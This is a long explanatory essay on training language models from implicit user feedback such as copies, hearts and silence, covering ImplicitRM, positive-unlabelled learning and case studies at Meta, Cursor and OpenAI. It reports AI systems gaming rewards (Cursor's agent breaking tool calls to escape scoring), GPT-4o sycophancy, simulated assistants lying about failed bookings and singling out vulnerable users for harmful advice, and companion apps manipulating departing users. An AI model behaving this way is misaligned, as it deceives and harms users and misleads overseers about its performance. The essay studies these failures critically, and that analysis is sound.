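*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), a longer account of the work, reports how people responded in 227 training sessions. In 125 of them, the volunteer rewarded most correct moves and ignored most wrong ones. In 93, the volunteer usually responded to both. The volunteer punished wrong moves and ignored correct ones in only 6 sessions, and rarely responded at all in the other 3.

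Suppose the dog makes a move that has a 25% chance of being right, and the trainer, who misjudges 10% of moves, does nothing. The table shows what her silence means under the researchers' model.

| Trainer's habit | Chance of silence after a right move | Chance of silence after a wrong move | Chance that the move was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 90% of moves she thinks right, punishes 10% of those she thinks wrong | 18% | 82% | 7% |
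| Rewards 10% of moves she thinks right, punishes 90% of those she thinks wrong | 82% | 18% | 60% |
| Responds to 90% of both | 10% | 10% | 25% |

A program that assumes the wrong habit can therefore learn the opposite of what the trainer meant. To avoid this, the program starts with situations where her rewards have shown which move is right. If she has rewarded the dog for running left at a certain rat, the program checks how she responded when the dog ran elsewhere. If she usually did nothing, her silence probably means disapproval, and the program can interpret it the same way for rats where she has given no rewards. It alternates between estimating her habit and estimating what she wants until the estimates settle.

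In a study with 43 volunteers, 26 of whom finished at least one session, the dog learned the right response to every rat in 50% of sessions with this program and 23% with a version that ignored silence. In an earlier study, the version that ignores silence scored 53%, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treat rewards and punishments as numbers. That gain can't have come from interpreting silence, so the later study is the relevant one here.

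The second study probably shows the method at its best, because most of its volunteers were experienced dog trainers, who tend to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. When Loftin, Peng and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train the same dog, the workers responded to both right and wrong moves in 85% of sessions, so their silence would reveal less about what they wanted.

In about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer's habit also changed between the first half and the second. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy in which trainers gradually stop praising good actions as the program adopts them. If the program treats this silence as disapproval, it may unlearn those actions.

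Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested whether a program learns better when it counts silence as approval or as disapproval. Their 26 volunteers judged moves in videos of the game Pac-Man and were silent about 30% of the time. The program learned best when it counted silence as approval, even if the researchers had told the volunteers that silence would count as disapproval. This may have worked mainly because most of the moves deserved approval. The moves in the videos were better than random ones, and a program that treated them all as good also did better than one that treated them all as bad.

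A trainer's silence is evidence only if she is watching. Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, designed a robot that tries new moves when someone is watching and otherwise keeps to moves that people have approved. In a simulation where the trainer watched 20 of 100 attempts, this robot earned 44% more reward than one that ignored attention. In a test with ten people, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers told the robot when someone was watching, but the developer of a chat assistant usually doesn't know when users are paying attention.

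The dog's trainers had also agreed to teach, and they gave feedback every few seconds. A chat user may copy only one answer a month, which is too little to learn her habits from. A developer therefore has to pool data from many users and use the prompt and answer to estimate how likely a user is to react.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

The pooled log contains some answers that users copied and many more that they didn't. If users copy only answers they like, the copied ones are all positive examples, while the rest are a mixture of liked and disliked answers. Training a classifier on such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, compare it to learning from medical records, which list diagnosed diseases but not the ones a patient doesn't have, so someone with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it.

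An uncopied answer always has two explanations, so the developer needs an assumption about how users decide what to copy. The simplest is that they are equally likely to copy any answer they like. If the action propensity is a constant *a*, then for any answer:

P(copied) = *a* × P(liked)

Under this assumption, a developer can count every uncopied answer as a dislike and the model will still rank answers correctly, because its scores will all be too low by the same factor. If *a* is 20% and the model predicts a 14% chance of a copy, dividing by *a* gives a 70% chance that the user likes the answer.

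The developer still has to find *a*. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) describes a common method, which is to train a model to predict copies and average its predictions over the answers that users copied. This works if practically everyone would like those answers, because then only *a* limits how often people copy them. But suppose users like 70% of every kind of answer and copy 20% of the ones they like. The model then predicts 14% for every answer, so the developer sets *a* to 14% instead of 20%. Dividing the predictions by 14% gives 100%, which implies that users like every answer.

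For reinforcement learning, a wrong constant may not matter much. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for the second stage of RLHF, has the assistant write several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every score is too low by the same factor, the order stays the same. It also does little harm if users copy more from factual answers than from chat, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt.

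Training a reward model on copies does harm when users are more likely to copy one answer to a prompt than another for reasons other than liking it more. Suppose an assistant can use either a checklist or a few paragraphs to explain why a sourdough loaf is dense. If 60% of users like the checklist and half of those copy it, its copy rate is 30%. If 80% like the paragraphs but only a fifth of those copy them, the copy rate is 16%. A reward model that predicts copies will score the checklist higher, and training will push the assistant toward the answer that fewer users like.

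### How ImplicitRM divides up the uncopied answers

Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. The method allows the action propensity to differ from answer to answer. Every answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the user likes it and whether she is inclined to act. She copies it only if both are true. The percentages below assume a 70% chance that she likes the answer and a 20% chance that she is inclined to act.

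| Group | Does she copy it? | Probability before checking the log | Probability if she didn't copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, inclined to act | Yes | 14% | 0% |
| Liked, not inclined to act | No | 56% | 65% |
| Disliked, inclined to act | No | 6% | 7% |
| Disliked, not inclined to act | No | 24% | 28% |

Two small neural networks supply the estimates, one for liking and one for acting. Both take their input from a language model that has read the prompt and the answer, and that doesn't change during training. Each round of training has four steps:

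1. The networks estimate the probabilities of liking and acting for a batch of answers.
2. The algorithm puts each copied answer in the first group and divides each uncopied one among the other three, as in the last column.
3. It treats those shares as labels. For the liking network, the uncopied answer above counts as 65% liked and 35% disliked. For the acting network, it counts as 7% inclined to act and 93% not.
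4. It adjusts both networks slightly toward these labels and starts again with the next batch.

Google's expectation-maximisation method for email search worked in much the same way, but it modelled whether users examined a result instead of whether they acted. After training, the developer keeps the network that predicts liking as the reward model.

### Results with simulated users

Wang and colleagues had no real copying data with known preferences, so they simulated it. They took three public datasets in which people or a language model had rated answers, and split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked. They hid the dislike labels and some of the like labels in the training data, but kept all the labels in the test data.

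The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Training method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every uncopied answer counts as a dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Plain inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
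| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting did poorly because, unlike the recommender method of Saito and colleagues, it doesn't subtract the excess dislikes. If users liked 700 of 1,000 answers and copied 140, it would count 700 likes but also count all 860 uncopied answers as dislikes. The model would then learn that users like 45% of answers instead of 70%.

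ImplicitRM beats the best alternative by much less than it beats the naive method. The best alternative was a positive-unlabelled method on two of the datasets and a method for learning from noisy labels on UltraFeedback. The noisy-label method also had a lower average error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

R² also makes the naive model look like a worse guide for reinforcement learning than it is, because it penalises scores that are too low even when they rank the answers correctly.

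The methods performed more similarly as simulated users copied more. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than the naive method's when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and about 0.10 higher when they copied 90%. Correcting for silence therefore helps most when people seldom act. But real users may act far less often than in any of these tests, since only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a heart.

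The simulation also left out the problem that ImplicitRM is meant to solve. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the chance that a simulated user acted depended only on whether the answer was liked. Every liked answer therefore had the same chance of being copied, whether it was a checklist or a chat about the weekend. These tests can show that the method works when likes are missing, but not that it works when users' propensity to act varies between kinds of answer.

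When Wang and colleagues disabled one part of ImplicitRM at a time, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.244 in one version and 0.219 in the other. The paper's text and table conflict on which version lacked which part, so we can't tell which part contributed more. One version froze the acting network, and the researchers take the drop as evidence that propensities vary. But freezing the network at a wrong value would lower R² even if the true propensity were constant.

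They then used reward models trained on the safety data to fine-tune two assistants with GRPO. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge whether the assistants responded safely to harmful requests. The table shows the share of safe responses from the larger assistant, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Reward model that counts silence as dislike | Best of the other methods tested | ImplicitRM |
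|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.8% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| StrongReject | 90.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

The smaller assistant also did best with ImplicitRM on all three tests. These results are better evidence than R² that the reward models differ in ways that affect training. But the judge counted refusals as safe, so an assistant that refused every request would score 100%. The comparison also does not measure how helpful the assistants remained.

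The simulated users also liked safe answers and disliked harmful ones, because the researchers based the users' preferences on safety ratings. A real user who asks how to hide malware from antivirus software would probably like a harmful answer and copy it. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for complying when it should have refused. A reward model trained on what real users copy could therefore make an assistant less safe, even if it measured their preferences perfectly.

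### Why copies can't separate liking from acting

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the probabilities of the four groups are correct. But the algorithm calculates those probabilities from its own estimates of liking and acting, which it is still learning, so the proof doesn't show that training will produce correct probabilities.

Suppose users copy 20% of a certain kind of answer. All of these explanations fit:

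| Users like | They copy, of those they like | Chance that the user liked an uncopied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 80% | 6.25% |

The algorithm has the same weakness here as Google's method for email search. If its networks start at any of these explanations, training leaves them there, no matter how many copies the log contains.

Seeing many kinds of answer can help a model separate the probability that a user likes an answer from the probability that the user acts on liking it, because its estimates have to follow some pattern across answers. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, call this separation "clearly impossible in general", but prove that it becomes nearly possible if both probabilities follow logistic (S-shaped) curves with different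 parameters. The data then determine the two curves, but not which one describes liking.

*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) settles this by assuming that the true class (here, whether the user likes the answer) depends more strongly on the measured features than the labelling does (here, whether the user reacts, for example by copying the answer). That could easily be false for an assistant, because the presence of code in an answer may affect whether users copy it much more than whether they like it.

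ImplicitRM has the same ambiguity. Its two networks have the same design and input, and swapping them leaves the overall training objective unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't determine which network learns liking and which learns acting, so the outcome may depend on their random starting values. In the published tests, the first network did learn to predict liking, but Wang and colleagues don't discuss what would prevent a swap.

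Weng and Engelhard found that such exchanges happen. They simulated 4,000 patients. Half would eventually develop a disease, and half of those were still undiagnosed when the records ended. They measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a model trained on the true labels scored 0.90.

| Method | Diagnosis time depends on the patient's features | Diagnosis time doesn't depend on them |
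|---|---|---|
| Counts every undiagnosed patient as healthy | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Estimates disease and diagnosis from all the features | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Estimates diagnosis only from the features that affect it | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The second method did worse than making no correction, and in the last column it did worse than guessing. Its model of diagnosis had learned which patients were ill, so the disease model had little useful left to learn. That column is the closest to Wang and colleagues' simulation, because every patient with the disease had the same chance of being diagnosed in time. ImplicitRM evidently avoided the problem in that simulation, but a developer with real logs and no true labels couldn't tell whether it had done so on their data.

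The third method worked because the researchers knew which features affected diagnosis. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, also report better classifiers when they allow for biased labelling, even if they don't fully know what causes the bias. For an assistant, the user's device is plausibly a feature that affects labelling, because copying is awkward on a phone. If people ask the same questions and like the same answers on both devices, but copy 10% of answers on a phone and 40% on a computer, they are four times as likely to copy an answer they like when using a computer. The developer can correct for that difference without knowing exactly how often people copy answers they like on either device.

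This wouldn't solve the problem with the checklist, though, because an answer's format can affect both whether people like it and whether they copy it, on any device. The 30% and 16% copy rates could mean that people like the checklist more, or only that it is easier to use elsewhere.

Weng and Engelhard also tested their methods on real records of 33,137 children, 1.28% of whom had an autism diagnosis when the training data ended. All the positive-unlabelled methods they tried did better than counting the undiagnosed children as negative. They could check this because later records showed which children received a diagnosis. Waiting doesn't produce the missing labels for an assistant, because a satisfied user who doesn't copy an answer is unlikely to come back and copy it later.

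### Using answers that an older model wrote

A company's log contains answers from the model it had at the time. To predict how users would react to a new model, a developer can weight each logged reaction by how much more likely the new model is to give that answer:

weight = P(new model writes the answer) / P(old model wrote the answer)

Statisticians call these importance weights. The denominator, called the propensity, is the probability that the old model would give that answer, and the developer can calculate it exactly if she still has the old model and its settings. Suppose the old model answered the sourdough question with the checklist 20% of the time and the paragraphs 80% of the time, while the new model uses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each reaction to the checklist then counts as 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each reaction to the paragraphs as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If users copied the checklist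 60 times and the paragraphs 128 times in 1,000 logged answers, those copies count as 180 and 64. The total is 244, so the developer correctly predicts a copy rate of 24.4% for the new model.

Real text allows far more than two possible answers. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the weight is the product of the per-token ratios. If the new model is 5% more likely to choose each token, the weight for a 200-token answer is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1/29,000. Because the weights vary so much, a single copied answer can determine the whole estimate.

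In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, but the weights still spread out quickly. Suppose the old model chooses between two equally likely words at each step, and the new model chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and their average square is 1.01. For a 200-token answer, the average squared weight is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, so 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 137 unweighted ones. For a 1,000-token answer, the average squared weight is about 21,000, so 1,000 weighted answers are less informative than one unweighted answer.

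Training algorithms keep the weights small by giving up some accuracy. The options for RLHF that Wang and colleagues list include two such algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and the more recent group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO). PPO uses a separate ratio for each token and stops rewarding the model for moving a ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. GSPO uses the whole answer's weight but reduces it to a typical ratio per token. For a 200-token answer, it takes the 200th root, which turns a weight of 17,000 back into 1.05.

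These limits suit small updates within one training run, where the old and new models are nearly the same. They can't correct a year-old log for a very different model, because an answer that should have a weight of 17,000 and one that should have a weight of 1/29,000 end up with almost equal weights. The estimate then mostly reflects the old model's answers.

A developer can instead weight broad types of answer, as in the example with the checklist and the paragraphs. This keeps the weights moderate, but it is accurate only if users react the same way to every answer of a type, whichever model wrote it. A developer can also score the new model's answers with a reward model, which needs no weights, but the scores become less reliable as those answers become less like the ones in the log. Cursor avoids old data by collecting new reactions after every update, which requires enough users to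 produce them within hours.

Even perfect importance weights would correct only for which answers users saw. In the sourdough example, the weights correctly predict that moving from the old model to the new one raises the copy rate from 18.8% to 24.4%. But the share of users who like their answer falls from 76% to 68%.

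## What happened when companies trained models on these signals?

Several companies have trained assistants on their users' reactions and published accounts of the results. The reactions usually improved, but the assistants also developed unwanted habits. At Meta and Cursor, many of these habits came from how the company scored answers that got no reaction. OpenAI's best-known failure had more to do with ratings users gave on purpose.

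### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant on hearts, which users give by pressing and holding a message. Users do this deliberately, so a heart is closer to a thumbs-up, although Han and colleagues call it implicit feedback. Every message without a heart was labeled 0, so the training also used users' silence.

They chose hearts because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the assistant one to two weeks after their first day. Thumbs-up ratings also predicted this, but less strongly. The comparison controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who enjoy the product may simply give more hearts and keep using it.

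A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the team built a training set of a million messages, 100,000 of which had a heart. This makes the reward model's predictions too high, but it should still rank messages in much the same order. In tests on later conversations, the model scored a message with a heart higher than a message without one in about 85% of random pairs.

The model was also good at predicting how new versions of the assistant would affect hearts. For ten versions that Meta had not trained on hearts, the team averaged the model's scores over the same 10,000 prompts and compared each average with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful.

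The team then used the model as a reward, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score. The team gave randomly chosen users three versions, which differed only in the weight on hearts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
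| Score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one, though even the version with the most hearts received them on only 0.13% of its messages. The statistics treat every message as independent, but one user can send many messages and give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger than the paper reports. The 28% gain would probably remain statistically significant under a stricter test (p = 0.000000004), but the 9.7% gain might not (p = 0.034).

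The reward model gave low scores to refusals, including correct ones. If a user asks how to break into a car and the assistant refuses, she is unlikely to send a heart, so the refusal gets the same label as a useless answer. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team left them in and relied on the safety model to compensate. A method like ImplicitRM, which is meant to separate whether a user liked a response from whether she reacted to it, wouldn't solve this, because a user who wanted the harmful answer probably did dislike the refusal.

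The goodbyes are a clearer case of misread silence. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The same friendly words in the middle of a conversation would more often get no reaction, which would be recorded as a 0. Like the checklist in the sourdough example, a goodbye gets more reactions than other answers for reasons besides its quality.

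Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user kept typing gibberish, it said goodbye every time.

But goodbyes can explain only a little of the 28% gain. If they are twice as likely as other messages to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a change in tone. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. The team also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so an increase in hearts does not necessarily mean better information.

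Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can learn from labels on individual answers instead of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. On a public dataset, accuracy was only 3% lower than with comparisons. This is encouraging for companies whose users see one answer at a time, but in that test a person had judged every answer, so a label of 0 meant that someone preferred another answer, not that nobody had reacted.

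### Why another Meta team stopped short of a direct reward

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to use the characters more, so continued use was a goal for them as well as a sign of satisfaction.

One of their models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes of an answer. This signal resembles the one in the BlenderBot experiment, where any reply counted as a success. Other models predicted hearts, thumbs and written feedback.

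In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up mostly agreed with a preference model, which the team had trained on annotators' choices between answers. But they found four biases that made such signals unsuitable as a direct reward:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. The reward models therefore preferred long answers to clarifying questions.
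- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, which led the models to favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role play and making images. A model could predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the answer.
- The models paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer.

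The last two biases should do less harm when training compares several answers to the same prompt, because those answers share the same use and history. The first two are harder to avoid because they favour one answer over another, which is much the same problem that Han and colleagues had with goodbyes.

The twelfth version then failed. The team normally used reward models to compare each version's answers with the previous version's. On conversations from real users, the twelfth version won 70.7% of these comparisons, while successful versions had won between 50% and 65%. On internal test conversations, it won only 43.7%. When real users tried it, the number of people using the characters barely changed, but those people used them 2.9% less.

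Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model toward answers the reward model couldn't rate reliably. They now aim for a score of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. But the main reward came from annotators' preferences, and the paper doesn't say that the twelfth version trained directly on user signals. Its failure is therefore better evidence against optimizing too hard for any reward model's scores than against training on user signals.

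After this, the team used the predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. For each prompt, a model wrote several answers, reward models ranked them, and the best became an example to imitate if its score was high enough. The later reinforcement learning didn't use the user signals. A biased signal could therefore do only limited damage, because it could only influence the choice among a few existing answers.

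Selection isn't safe by itself, though. Han and colleagues' training also picked the best of four answers, but repeated this for about 10,000 steps. If each step favours slightly more affectionate answers than the last, the assistant can end up saying things it would almost never have said at the start.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters at all, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used them when they did. Depth can mislead by itself because it also rises if light users leave.

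We can't tell from these gains how much the user signals helped, because no published test compares training with and without them. Other changes clearly mattered. Letting characters make images on request raised breadth by 1.7%. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%, which fits with the problems of learning from an old model's answers.

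The reward model isn't always the cause of a bad habit. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team had to clean up the prompts too.

### When a coding agent can avoid being scored

Cursor went further and used users' live reactions as a direct reward for Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a company can realistically simulate a programmer's computer for training, but not the programmer using it. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the piece to March 2026.

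As with its Tab model, Cursor gives users the current version of its agent, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version Cursor is improving. In a test on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

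Both measures rely partly on silence. An edit counts as a success if nobody removes it, and an answer looks better if nobody complains. The gains are small, but both measures improved. A user who deletes bad code or complains about it also gives fairly direct evidence that they didn't want it.

Composer also learned to affect which cases Cursor scored. The agent reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which have to be in the right format. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task.

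Suppose the agent gets 1 point for a success, loses 1 for a failure, and gets nothing for a discarded case. On a task with a 30% chance of success, trying averages −0.4 points, so the agent scores better by making a broken call, which is discarded. Now suppose the agent faces 60 easy tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, where it succeeds 30% of the time.

| | Tries every task | Breaks its tool calls on hard tasks |
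|---|---|---|
| Tasks that count toward the score | 100 | 60 |
| Successes | 66 | 54 |
| Success rate in the training data | 66% | 90% |

The model's own behaviour removes from the training data the cases that would have been failures, so the data now look much better even though users get less done. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

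The thumbs models at Meta had the opposite fault and undervalued clarifying questions, because a question usually got no thumbs-up and that counted against it. At Cursor, a question got no penalty, which made it safer than an edit, so the agent asked too many. The user might have been happy with the question in both cases, but what the model learned depended on the score the company gave to an answer that users hadn't judged.

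Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide, because real users trying to get work done will object. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave a task visibly unfinished, but less convincing for faults users don't notice, such as a security flaw in code that appears to work.

The company also expects the feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs. Users now usually respond within an hour of an edit. If they return only every few hours, there will be fewer reactions to learn from, but each will be about a finished piece of work.

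### Ratings and return visits in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The case shows that deliberate ratings can mislead too, which matters because developers might otherwise treat them as the truth when they interpret silence. It doesn't show what happens when a company trains on silence, because the ratings are explicit feedback and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI counted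 unrated answers as bad.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this can happen. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the assistant agree more, whether or not the user is right.

A small change in reward weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer does, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, but this is one way a signal could seem harmless in small tests and still change the assistant's behaviour when combined with other changes.

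Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, which it now says was the wrong decision.

A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds that return visits played a part. According to four employees, users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too inclined to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway. An internal review then concluded that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

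Return visits are implicit feedback. As far as these accounts show, OpenAI used them to choose between finished versions, not as a reward in training. Choosing this way is still optimisation, though much weaker than training. A company that makes many versions and releases the one that brings the most people back will favour whatever brings them back, including flattery.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement about the update, which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Waiting to see whether users return might not fix this, because daily return visits had also favored that version. Return visits may be better at distinguishing a useful assistant from a useless one than from a flattering one.

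OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also called too sycophantic. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo that October set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Models that learn which users to mislead

Companies can't ethically experiment on real users to see how badly a model might learn to treat them, so researchers have used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had language models play users who rated an assistant's answers. They repeatedly trained the assistant, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

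In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the assistant well if it encouraged them. The assistant gave mostly safe advice at first but learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

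Unsurprisingly, an assistant encourages drug use if every user rewards it for doing so. The more important result came from a version of the experiment in which only 2% of users did so. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their drug use, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour earns the highest reward because misleading the 2% doesn't reduce the reward from the other 98%.

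Such behaviour would be hard to find by reading logs. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a reviewer who checked 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the behaviour either. The assistant trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

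The experiments rewarded models based on users' ratings, not continued use. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable for them to learn much from it. They chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that one of the four was unrealistic. The results show that models trained this way can learn to identify and exploit vulnerable users if those users' feedback rewards it, but they don't show how often real users' feedback rewards this behavior.

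The GPT-4o update has since provided some evidence from a real product, at least for flattery. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites work in which models trained on narrow, unsafe data began to behave harmfully in other areas. It also cites a finding that penalising a model for drifting from its original version, as Han and colleagues did, reduces such problems but makes the model perform worse.

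### What people do when an app won't let them leave

If a company rewarded an assistant for continued use, the assistant would have the most to gain from persuading a user to stay when the user said goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, respond to goodbyes.

In records from three chatbots, most conversations ended without a goodbye, even though these products encourage people to treat the chatbot as a companion. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, though more than half of the longest ones did.

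The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

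In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six scripted replies, and people could leave or stay.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
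| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint of a secret made people curious, and several of the other replies provoked them into answering back. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people sent at least one more message. In about three quarters, people repeated that they wanted to leave. Some called the companion creepy, and many were just being polite.

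This is direct evidence against treating continued use as approval. Someone who replies "You can't stop me" has continued the conversation within 10 minutes, so a model like the one Nie and colleagues trained would count the companion's last message as a success. It would usually count the peaceful goodbye as a failure, even though most people then left as they had intended. By contrast, training on hearts pushed Meta's assistant toward ending conversations too soon.

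The study doesn't show why the apps behave like this. De Freitas and colleagues say it could come from training that optimises the model, from the developers' instructions or from a side effect of fine-tuning. The companies benefit when people stay, but that doesn't establish the cause, because a company might also benefit if its model had copied clingy characters from fiction.

A company could try to detect manipulation by checking whether it drives people away later. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the companion said it needed the user, and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. It was 43 after the companion hinted at a secret, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. These were intentions about an imaginary app, but they suggest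 that measuring return visits may be least likely to detect the tactic that kept people longest.

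## How can a developer check what silence means?

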